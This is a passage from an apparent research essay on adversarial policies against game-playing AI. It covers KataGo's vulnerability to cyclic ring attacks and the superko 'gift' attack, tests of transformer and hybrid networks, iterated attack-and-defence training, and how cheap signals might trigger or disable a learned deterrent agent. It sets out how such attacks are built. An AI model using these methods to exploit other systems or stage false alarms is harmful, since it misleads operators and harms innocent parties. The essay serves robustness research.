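m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + Σ m(k→i)

where ℓ(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, and the sum runs over i's neighbours k in the group other than j. For simplicity, assume that no two stones share a liberty.

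This gives the right answer if the group has no loops, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a straight line of 24 stones with five liberties, every stone eventually counts five and stays at five. If the same 24 stones form a ring, the messages keep going round. After 24 steps, a stone with no liberties of its own has received all five from each direction and counts ten. After 48 steps it counts 20. KataGo's layers are trained separately, so the real error may not follow this pattern exactly, but any large overcount would make the ring look much safer than it is.

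A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a message had already passed through. That would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and self-play offers almost no reward for it. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually reported in Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

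Wu said he was more than 70% confident in this account. Even if its details are wrong, he expects the main reason to be the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples.

### How well the explanation fits

Wu edited many of the misjudged positions so that the inner group was still surrounded but the stones around it no longer linked into a ring. The misjudgement consistently went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. Wu described this test in reply to a forum user who doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties. If the ring causes the misjudgement, KataGo should solve those problems, since they don't contain a ring.

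The effect of extra training data supports the other half of the explanation. KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games from positions with rings, and within two months the network's predictions for many such positions had changed greatly. The network was still convolutional, so convolutions do not prevent it from learning to judge at least some rings.

Other facts are harder to explain as a miscount of liberties. KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, because a hand-written routine includes liberty counts in the network's input. According to Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo, this input only marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network still has to estimate larger numbers. But the input should reveal the danger once the ring has only three liberties left. If KataGo remains confident until one move before the capture, a miscount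 is unlikely to be the only cause.

Wang and colleagues observed that KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing. Such a group has no closed loop for messages to travel around. Perhaps the network treats two stones as connected when the opponent is unlikely to separate them, which would close the loop in practice, but the simple counting method doesn't predict this.

KataGo also has a faster way to spread information than passing it from neighbour to neighbour. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he added components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, which help with questions such as who is ahead. A summary of the whole board probably doesn't help much with tracing which stones are connected, so this is only a minor objection.

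In the same interview, Wu says people are "not entirely sure" why networks make this mistake. He also describes a second rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops around and connects to itself through two eyes that look false but work as real ones, so the group lives.

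A network that relied on the usual eye rule would underrate such a group, but the cyclic attack depends on KataGo overrating one, so the rule can't explain the attack by itself. It suggests a broader version of Wu's idea, in which networks learn several shortcuts from ordinary groups and more than one of them fails on rings.

### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutions caused the weakness, a different type of network should not have it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a Go program around a vision transformer. In a transformer, each part of the input can draw on every other part in a single layer, so information does not have to travel step by step across the board.

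Their network had 16 layers and trained for 563 V100 days, using only self-play games from itself and its predecessors. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation per move, but the team estimates that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

At that same setting, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary. The team made this adversary by training the original one further against the transformer. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer with the cyclic attack, at 65,536 visits.

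In a sample game on FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page, the transformer makes much the same mistake, although the adversary plays differently. The adversary starts its inner group in the centre at move 17, and the transformer completes a ring around it at move 248. The transformer captures the inner group at move 255, but the adversary builds another in the same space. By move 283 the transformer can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

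Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because it may never reach the positions that would correct the mistake. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, but leave open whether the problem lies in deep learning more generally and whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

The experiment does show that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, so the difficulty of sending information over long distances is unlikely to be the full explanation either. A transformer still has to learn which stones are connected and how many liberties they have, and it could learn a shortcut that works on everything except rings. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result is consistent with the part of his explanation about rare examples.

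One of the professional games also suggests that a new type of network can have an old weakness when its training lacks the relevant examples. FAR AI's transformer lost to Ryan Li after falling behind in the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo had trained on hand-built positions from that sequence, but the transformer had not. The transformer won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the sequence.

### Mixing the two designs

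*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which combine information from across the board. The paper compares ResTNet with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, both trained on a million games between strong amateurs on an online Go server.

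| | 10 convolutional blocks | 7 convolutional and 3 transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Games won against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The first row gives the average squared error on a scale where +1 means that Black will own a point at the end and −1 means that White will. A completely confident wrong prediction scores 4, and a prediction of 0 scores 1. The hybrid is therefore much better than the convolutional network at judging rings, but its average error is no lower than if it had always predicted 0. It also improved on ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away, which suggests that access to distant information does help.

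For the second row, Ju and colleagues took 24 positions with rings from the published games against KataGo and had the adversary play 30 games from each. The adversary did not train against either network, so 23.9% may greatly underestimate how often the hybrid would lose to an attacker trained against it. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, further training raised the adversary's win rate against the transformer from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer searched far more in the second test.

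The convolutional network in this comparison learned entirely from human games and still lost 70.4% of the time, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. Rings are rare in human games too, which again points to a lack of examples. This evidence is limited because both networks were small and every game started with a ring already on the board, so some of the losses may only reflect weak play in a difficult position.

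The type of network and the training method could also make each other's effects worse. In the online discussion where Wu set out his theory, another commenter imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to play more cautiously there. The attacker switches to the top right, the network adapts to that and forgets what it learned about the top left, and the cycle repeats from corner to corner indefinitely. The commenter argued that the network can't simply avoid rings everywhere, because nobody can win at Go that way.

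### The gift attack

KataGo has at least one serious blind spot unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a December 2023 version of KataGo by getting it to give up two stones for no gain.

The trick depends on the superko rule:

1. KataGo has a single stone in a small space and adds a second one beside it.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
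3. KataGo now needs to recapture that one stone. Doing so would leave a single KataGo stone where the first one stood, exactly as the board was before step 1, so superko forbids it.

The adversary arranges the position so that this rescues one of its dead groups, which costs KataGo the game.

KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with superko and its input marks every move that the rule currently forbids. When KataGo adds the second stone, the recapture is still two moves away, so the input does not yet mark it as forbidden. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without superko.

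Changing the superko setting in these positions doesn't change the raw network's predictions, so the network seems not to detect that the rule matters there. This is probably because the exact form of the rule almost never affects the result of a game. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary play, but usually after a different order of moves that makes the recapture legal and the shape harmless. The network appears to have learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception.

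Both the policy head and the value head miss the problem, but it is only two or three moves deep. Search therefore corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of a ring, where the decisive mistake can come many more moves before the capture.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to its training log, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026 and included models that were stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and the run's self-play games were to switch to them shortly afterwards. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back. By November, the run's strongest reliably rated network was a transformer.

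Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions, and there is no mention of one in the training log. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after adopting the strongest of these networks, but gave no figures and did not mention rings. The networks' higher ratings don't show whether they judge rings correctly, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, in which large rings are presumably still rare.

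A good result on rings would also be hard to interpret. KataGo's training run had included ring positions for more than three years before transformers were added, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer never trained on any. To find out whether the transformer design itself helps, someone would have to train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games, then train a new adversary against each.

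## Trials of defences

A fair test of a defence uses an adversary that trained against the defended agent. The runner in the robot experiments learned to beat the adversary it practised against, but lost to the next one. Tseng and colleagues ran this test on the vision transformer and on two sets of Go networks that had trained on the cyclic attack, and all of them lost to newly trained adversaries. The team defined "robust" in three ways, because the seriousness of these losses depends on the definition.

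### Three measures of robustness

Human robustness compares the program's worst mistakes with ordinary human judgement. It is defined by a thought experiment in which an all-knowing observer can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of normal skill, who gets no benefit of hindsight. The program is human-robust against a set of opponents if this person could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, which in Go would mean winning a game that the program loses. Success through lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, doesn't count as intentional.

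Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the program. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less computation may exist. A program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so training an adversary to win 50% never requires more computation than training the program did. An attacker who can copy the weights needs no training computation to do this, so Tseng and colleagues measure robustness against gray-box attackers, who cannot copy them.

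Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, each program also played a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

The programs also defended less reliably than human amateurs, who can stop these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

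### Training KataGo on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. They later added positions that Go players had found online. The original adversary won far less often after several hundred million more training steps, and it eventually stopped winning.

New adversaries did much better. Each one in this table used 600 visits per move:

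| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with larger rings | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

Wang and colleagues produced the first of these by fine-tuning their original adversary. By December 2023 KataGo had received 3.3 times as much training on rings as the May network, but Tseng and colleagues could still beat it by fine-tuning the adversary further. The new adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer positions in which the attack works, so the adversary had to be more precise.

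The gift attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, worked at 512 visits, although this network is superhuman at about 64. The attack's win rate fell steeply once KataGo had more than 1,024 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that builds larger, oblong rings. It won most of its games even at 65,536 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save computation.

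The new adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The earlier test therefore underestimated how vulnerable the December network was.

People could use some of these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the narrow cyclic attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger rings, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

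The team did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so the results don't show how well KataGo's later training on rings has worked.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers kept the share of ring positions small because they mainly wanted a strong program. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness, so they tried a more intensive defence. They started with the 2022 network and its cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The team then froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary against it.

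With 16 or more visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of these games but rarely reached 100%, even though its opponents played badly.

Each victim's training data still included games from every previous round, which is probably why the victims did not forget one version of the attack while learning to stop the next. A commenter in the online discussion of rings had imagined a network with that problem. The victims did, however, fail to generalise. All nine adversaries won by capturing rings, but varied the position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. One adversary made the inner group very large. Others let the victim invade their territory and cut off the inner group itself. The last one built a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but each gave the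 adversary a new way to win.

The team tested the final victim against the last adversary in the series and against two others that, like an outside attacker, had never trained against the intermediate victims.

| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early non-cyclic adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
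| New, from the original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

The first new adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The victim could save its ring by capturing one of them, but instead plays a connecting move that lets the adversary take the whole ring.

At 512 visits, the victim searched slightly less than its opponents, but this doesn't explain its losses. The two new adversaries and the gift adversary won 13% to 29% of games against the 512-visit victim even when they didn't search at all.

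The low win rates at 4,096 visits do not establish that the victim is safe if it thinks for long enough, even though both new adversaries had stopped improving. Progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary barely improved for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with a lot of search. The last adversary in the series trained against at most 512 visits but won 42% of games at 65,536, which shows that the final victim also has weaknesses at high search.

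The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims searching with 16 or more visits, so those victims looked secure at the time. The last adversary beat all of them, even when they used much more search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck improving a mediocre attack.

The defence made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of games against the final victim, a gap of about 107 rating points. The final victim was still clearly superhuman.

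### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Blocking an attack took 31 days on average, and finding the next one took 568. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 days of training, although the adversary it faced had taken 2,223 days to train.

Roughly 96% of the compute added to defend KataGo went into finding attacks. Of the 28,296 V100 GPU-days used to produce the final victim, the original KataGo network took 21,681, the adversaries the victim practised against took about 6,330, and the defensive training itself took only 282.

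Training the new adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, took 1,401 days of compute, just under 5% of the victim's total. That percentage makes the defence look worse than it was, because most of the victim's compute went into ordinary playing strength. The attack used about 21% as much compute as the defence had added, so breaking the defence still took much less compute than building it, at least at 512 visits.

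By contrast, the figure for the last adversary in the series is too high. It totals 7,337 days, or 26% of the victim's, but most of those days were spent on earlier adversaries that the defender had also trained. The final round of attack took only 1,005 days.

Attackers can save even more by reusing old adversaries. The one that beat the May 2024 network cost 3,671 days in total, or 9% of KataGo's training. But it started from the May 2023 adversary, and fine-tuning it took just 293 days, or 0.7%. Anyone who had kept the older adversary could have attacked the new network at that price. (These percentages use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost than Wang and colleagues did. On the same basis, their original attack cost 10% instead of 14%.)

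Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. They stopped after nine rounds because they ran out of computation, so their series doesn't show whether the attacks would ever run out. A way to train adversaries with less computation would let developers cover many more attacks, but attackers could use it too.

### Training against many opponents

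In iterated training, the victim faces one new adversary at a time. Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained a victim against many opponents at once in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. The opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights. Each one trained for as many steps as the victim, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times as many steps in total as training the victim alone.

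Training victims against many opponents was tested as a defence in two simple games. In one, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps, but the defence took about 80 times as much computation. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these victims too.

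The results were better in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. At first, Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful attack on victims trained by self-play. They then added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols did not affect the score, so an ideal player would ignore them, but adversaries could now exploit the victims. The attack failed when the channel had only 10 symbols.

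Training against two opponents was enough to protect victims in this game. New adversaries had to train for at least as many steps as the victim to do better than the opponents it had trained against, and even with twice as many steps their advantage was small. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has. If so, Go could require a very large number of opponents, but nobody knows how many.

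Some researchers argue that the extra computation is often acceptable because a developer may have far more computing power than the attacker and can limit how often outsiders query the agent. Query limits would not help an open-source program like KataGo, which anyone can run as often as they like.

### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses its opponents more deliberately. It keeps a growing collection of policies and finds the equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one policy from the collection. It then trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. If self-play had produced Novice, Expert and Champion in the invented game from the theory section, PSRO would next search for a policy like Oddball. With exact best responses, exploitability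 eventually falls to zero. In practice, each step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the policy that training finds may be far from the best response.

Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, as methods that might discover the cyclic attack automatically and train agents to resist it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods over 7,000 training runs on five games in which researchers can measure exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. PSRO, DeepNash's training method and a neural version of fictitious play all failed to outperform simpler algorithms, including PPO, which was used to train the robots.

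Another of the simpler algorithms, magnetic mirror descent, shows what good self-play seems to require in these games. At each step, it chooses the policy π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The α term keeps the new policy close to a fixed reference policy ρ, such as random play, and the η term keeps it close to the current policy π_t. Together they damp the cycles that can occur in ordinary self-play. PPO has similar components, and Rudolph and colleagues think researchers had often dismissed it because they tuned it badly. Samuel Sokota, a member of the team, had helped develop magnetic mirror descent, but the team measured exploitability exactly and in the same way for every method.

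*NashPG* (2025) reports similar problems with the older methods. PSRO and neural fictitious play often improved more slowly than the algorithm it proposes, and DeepNash's method sometimes stopped improving after a good start. Where games were too large to calculate exploitability exactly, the researchers estimated it by training an adversary against each policy.

These comparisons don't show what would work in Go. In games with hidden information, the difficulty is often mixing actions in the right proportions so that the opponent can't predict them, whereas KataGo's problem is that it misjudges positions it rarely sees. PSRO might help if one of its trained responses happened to use rings, but nobody appears to have tried it on a superhuman Go program.

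### Stratego programs against people

Stratego is a much larger test of these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted on a public server in 2022. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that its opponents had no reason to look for exploits, because they did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it. Nobody can now test it further, because DeepMind told Sokota's team that the code no longer works.

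Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, using self-play with the kind of damping described above. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. They found that reducing the randomness of its play too quickly during training often made the program easy to exploit.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played a 20-game series against Ataraxos, knowing that it would not adapt to him. The games took place over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and he earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. This is better evidence of robustness than ordinary matches, because a top player was trying to find weaknesses in a frozen policy and was paid to win.

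But Niemeijer played only 20 games, whereas the cyclic adversary played about a million. Strong Go players had also studied KataGo for years without finding its blind spots. Ataraxos's main results come from games against people and other programs, not against an adversary trained to beat it. The code is public, so other researchers could train one.

Like KataGo, Ataraxos plans as though its opponent were a copy of itself. A penalty in its search keeps it from straying far from the moves its network prefers. In one of the team's experiments, removing the penalty lowered its rating from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. Without the penalty, the search had begun to rely on quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. The penalty prevents this against the opponents the team tried, but an adversary could look for situations where the penalty fails.

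### Provable defences

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, train the victim and the attacker together, but let the attacker learn much faster. At each small step, the victim therefore faces something close to its strongest opponent and has little chance to overfit to a weak one. They prove that after T steps

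average exploitability ≤ lowest possible exploitability + δ

where T grows as a polynomial in 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions, among other quantities.

The proof assumes that the victim stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which a neural network does not do. Even without that problem, a bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a game as large as Go. The method would also take a great deal of compute in Go, because each small step of the victim requires a nearly optimal attacker. In the nine-round experiment, a single attacker took hundreds of V100 days and sometimes still got stuck.

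Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and on simulated sumo robots. In sumo, new attackers did worse against victims trained with the method than against victims trained by self-play or fictitious play. This result is encouraging but experimental, since the guarantee doesn't cover the networks that control the robots.

They also prove that if an attacker chooses the opponent's action with probability ε at each step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's total discounted reward changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound rules out almost nothing in long games. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 when ε is only 0.5%.

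Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, offer another provable defence for two-player games. They report that it made agents more robust than existing training methods did and improved their ordinary play. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* later tested PATROL in the video game StarCraft II, where the defence failed when the researchers changed the density of hostile agents and retrained them. Their attack works through third parties, so the result does not contradict a two-player guarantee, but it shows that such a guarantee may give little protection when the situation changes.

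### Victims that keep learning

All the attacks so far relied on the victim's policy staying fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim update itself while an adversary is still looking for an exploit. Their results give some reason for optimism, because a victim can learn to stop a known attack with far less training than the attacker needed to find it. But the victim would have to lose some games first, and recognise them as attacks or at least learn from them quickly. The developer would also give up the benefit of testing a fixed policy before using it.

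There is little direct evidence on whether continued training would protect a victim from an adversarial policy. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), victims kept training while an attacker learned which of their legal actions to remove. In Kuhn poker, one victim's average reward fell from −0.16 to about −0.3 within 2,000 games, then fluctuated between −0.2 and −0.4 for the remaining 13,000. In a larger poker game, the average fell from −0.06 to −1.9 and was still falling at the end. These attacks are more powerful than an adversarial policy, which cannot restrict the victim's choice of legal actions. A victim that has lost its best action may be unable to recover however well it learns. The experiments therefore show that continued training isn't always enough, but they don't show that it would fail against the cyclic attack.

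Continued learning also lets attackers target the victim by corrupting the rewards it learns from, which is impossible once its policy is frozen. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a game of T rounds in which the attacker adapts to the defence. One of the paper's algorithms keeps adjusting a setting of the defence, and its total shortfall compared with the best fixed setting grows only in proportion to √T. The average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is therefore about a tenth of what it is over 100. This guarantee is only relative to the settings available to the defender, so if all of them are poor, the algorithm can do no better than the best of them.

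## How odd signals could trigger or disable a learned deterrent

Every Go program that Tseng and colleagues defended against the cyclic attack still lost to some newly trained adversary. A learned deterrent might have similar blind spots. Because a deterrent works by giving another party a reason to hold back, a blind spot does harm only if somebody finds it and it either weakens that reason or triggers an undeserved punishment.

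### The challenger's choice

Suppose a challenger gains g by crossing a line and loses c if the defender punishes it. The defender punishes with probability p, which depends on what it observes. On average, crossing earns the challenger

g − p · c

so the challenger holds back when p · c is greater than g. This much is ordinary deterrence theory. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, describes deterrence as convincing someone that the expected punishment outweighs the value of acting, and he splits the expected punishment into its perceived cost and its perceived probability. The idea that an odd signal could push p up or down is an inference from the game experiments.

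With g = 10 and c = 40, the threshold is p = 0.25. If the defender normally punishes 90% of crossings, the challenger loses 26 per crossing on average (10 − 0.9 × 40 = −26). If a signal cuts p to 0.1, the challenger gains 6 on average. Any signal that brings p below 0.25 makes crossing worthwhile, even if the defender still punishes some crossings. A harsher punishment could make up for the lower probability, but at p = 0.1, c would have to exceed 100.

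The challenger acts on the p it expects, which may differ from the true p. If it thinks a signal has probability s of working, it expects a p of 0.9 − 0.8s, and crossing looks worthwhile only if s is above about 81%. A deterrent with a serious blind spot can therefore still work, as long as nobody is confident of having found it. Jervis describes an extreme case of deterrence by false belief. In the 1930s the British overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and fear of German bombing deterred them far more than Germany's actual plans and aircraft warranted.

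False alarms weaken deterrence too. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that a threat needs a matching assurance, because the pain has to depend on what the other side does. In the model, let q be the probability that the defender punishes a challenger that has not crossed the line. Holding back now costs q · c, so the challenger holds back only if

(p − q) · c > g

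At p = 0.9, deterrence fails once q rises above 0.65. With q = 0.7, the challenger loses 26 on average by crossing and 28 by holding back. The masked robot could beat its adversary by ignoring it, but a deterrent cannot use that defence, because an agent that ignores what the challenger does has p equal to q and gives the challenger no reason to hold back.

### Who would want a false alarm

Suppose the defender also loses 15 each time it punishes. If deterrence works and the agent judges correctly, the defender never takes this loss. In a false alarm, the defender loses 15 for nothing and the innocent party loses 40, not counting any retaliation.

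A third party might gain from that, such as the supplier's competitor in the earlier example of a program that guards a company's network. The competitor only has to send the signal, and somebody else is punished, so the size of c doesn't discourage the competitor unless the defender can trace the signal to its sender.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, discusses the same danger in nuclear deterrence, along with innocent errors such as a seagull or a meteor that looks like an aircraft or missile on radar. Most of his detailed examples come from novels, which he thought were more explicit than the analysts about how an accidental war might start. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, and a series of hasty responses leads to an American attack on Russia. In Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, an American general tries to commit his own country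 to a war he considers inevitable. These stories illustrate motives, but they aren't evidence that such schemes would succeed.

Sometimes the party facing punishment wants it. Jervis recounts that Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the warring factions there raided American property. Each faction thought American intervention would help it, so both began harassing Americans. This was not triggering in the strict sense, because they did cross Roosevelt's line. But c was effectively negative for them, so a more credible threat made crossing more attractive. A challenger that wanted a pretext for its own attack might prefer a false alarm, because it could then retaliate as the injured party.

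A challenger may also trigger false alarms repeatedly to exhaust or discredit the defender, which can disable the deterrent. The defender loses 150 over ten false alarms, and its operators may respond by making the agent slower to punish. If that lowers p for real crossings from 0.9 to 0.2, a challenger can cross without any special signal and still gain 2 on average.

A deterrent may be easy to discredit when crossings are rare. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a crossing, and the agent punishes 90% of crossings and 1% of innocent encounters. Over 1,000 encounters it punishes about 11 times, and ten of those punishments fall on innocent parties. Operators who see that record have good reason to doubt the next alarm, even if nobody has attacked the agent.

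### Why training may neglect punishment

When deterrence works, the situations that call for punishment seldom arise. Game theorists have studied a version of this problem. A Nash equilibrium puts little restriction on what a player would do in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, including those where an untested threat would have to be carried out. Selten explains in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that he had introduced perfect equilibrium to rule out unreasonable behaviour in such situations.

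The same gap appears in the defender's reward. Let x be the share of encounters in which a challenger crosses the line, and d the damage a crossing does. Leaving out false alarms, the defender's average loss per encounter is

x · (d + 15p)

If x is zero, every value of p gives the same result, so the agent can't learn from the reward when to punish. If x is 1% and the challengers don't react to the defender's policy, raising p from 0 to 0.9 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.135 per encounter, and training will push it towards never punishing. Punishing increases the agent's total reward only by reducing x later, and the agent has to learn this effect over many encounters.

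Even a player who understands this effect may have no reason to punish. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes Selten's example of a chain store that faces possible competitors in 20 markets, one after another. Fighting a competitor is costly. In the last market, no competitor is left to deter, so the store gives in. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the 19th market would not deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Selten still found it plausible that the store could deter competitors by fighting early on, but Trockel (1986) notes that formal analysis of the scenario does not support this. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, restored deterrence by letting the competitors suspect that the store might prefer to fight.

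A developer can build in such a preference by rewarding the agent for punishing crossings. This fixes the incentive but doesn't supply examples to learn from. Selten's 1975 refinement suggests a partial remedy. It supposes that players occasionally make mistakes, so play sometimes reaches every part of the game. A developer could make simulated challengers cross the line at random. If they cross once in 1,000 encounters, the agent sees about 1,000 crossings in a million encounters. But if only one crossing in 1,000 has the odd feature that an attacker would later use, the agent sees that feature about once.

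Game theory covers incentives in situations that play never reaches, but not how a neural network would judge those situations. The claim that networks judge them badly is an inference from Go, where large rings of stones are also rare in self-play and training on known rings left programs vulnerable to new variants. The inference is weaker for an agent whose developers train its judgement separately. For example, a program that guards a computer network could learn to recognise attacks from recordings of real ones, whether or not anyone was deterred during its training. It might still misjudge an attack unlike any in the recordings.

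### Cheap signals and costly evidence

Whether an attacker can exploit a poorly learned judgement depends partly on what the agent treats as evidence. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* summarises a distinction from the political scientist's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Signals can be easy to send and therefore easy to fake. Indices are features of an actor's behaviour that are too burdensome, or too much a part of the actor, to fake. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, so the distinction is not absolute.

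Ordinary training doesn't separate a crossing from the signals that accompany it. Suppose attacks on the company's servers have always come in short bursts late at night and have always left altered files. Both facts predict an attack equally well in the training data, so the deterrent may rely on either or both. A competitor could easily imitate the bursts, and a real attacker could avoid them, whereas altering the files is the crossing itself. Training would favor the files only if some examples contained faked or missing bursts. This application to machine learning is an inference, but it resembles Gleave's guess that the robot kickers had learned to react to a cue in the goalie's posture, which an adversary could exaggerate.

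Past deceptions offer little guidance on how well odd signals would work, because the people who planned them were trying to look plausible. Jervis observes that ingenious deceptions rarely succeed unless they fit what the target already believes. An adversarial policy doesn't need to look plausible, and the behaviour that beat the robots and KataGo looked absurd to human observers. A learned deterrent may be vulnerable to both plausible and absurd deceptions.

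### How closely a deterrent resembles a game

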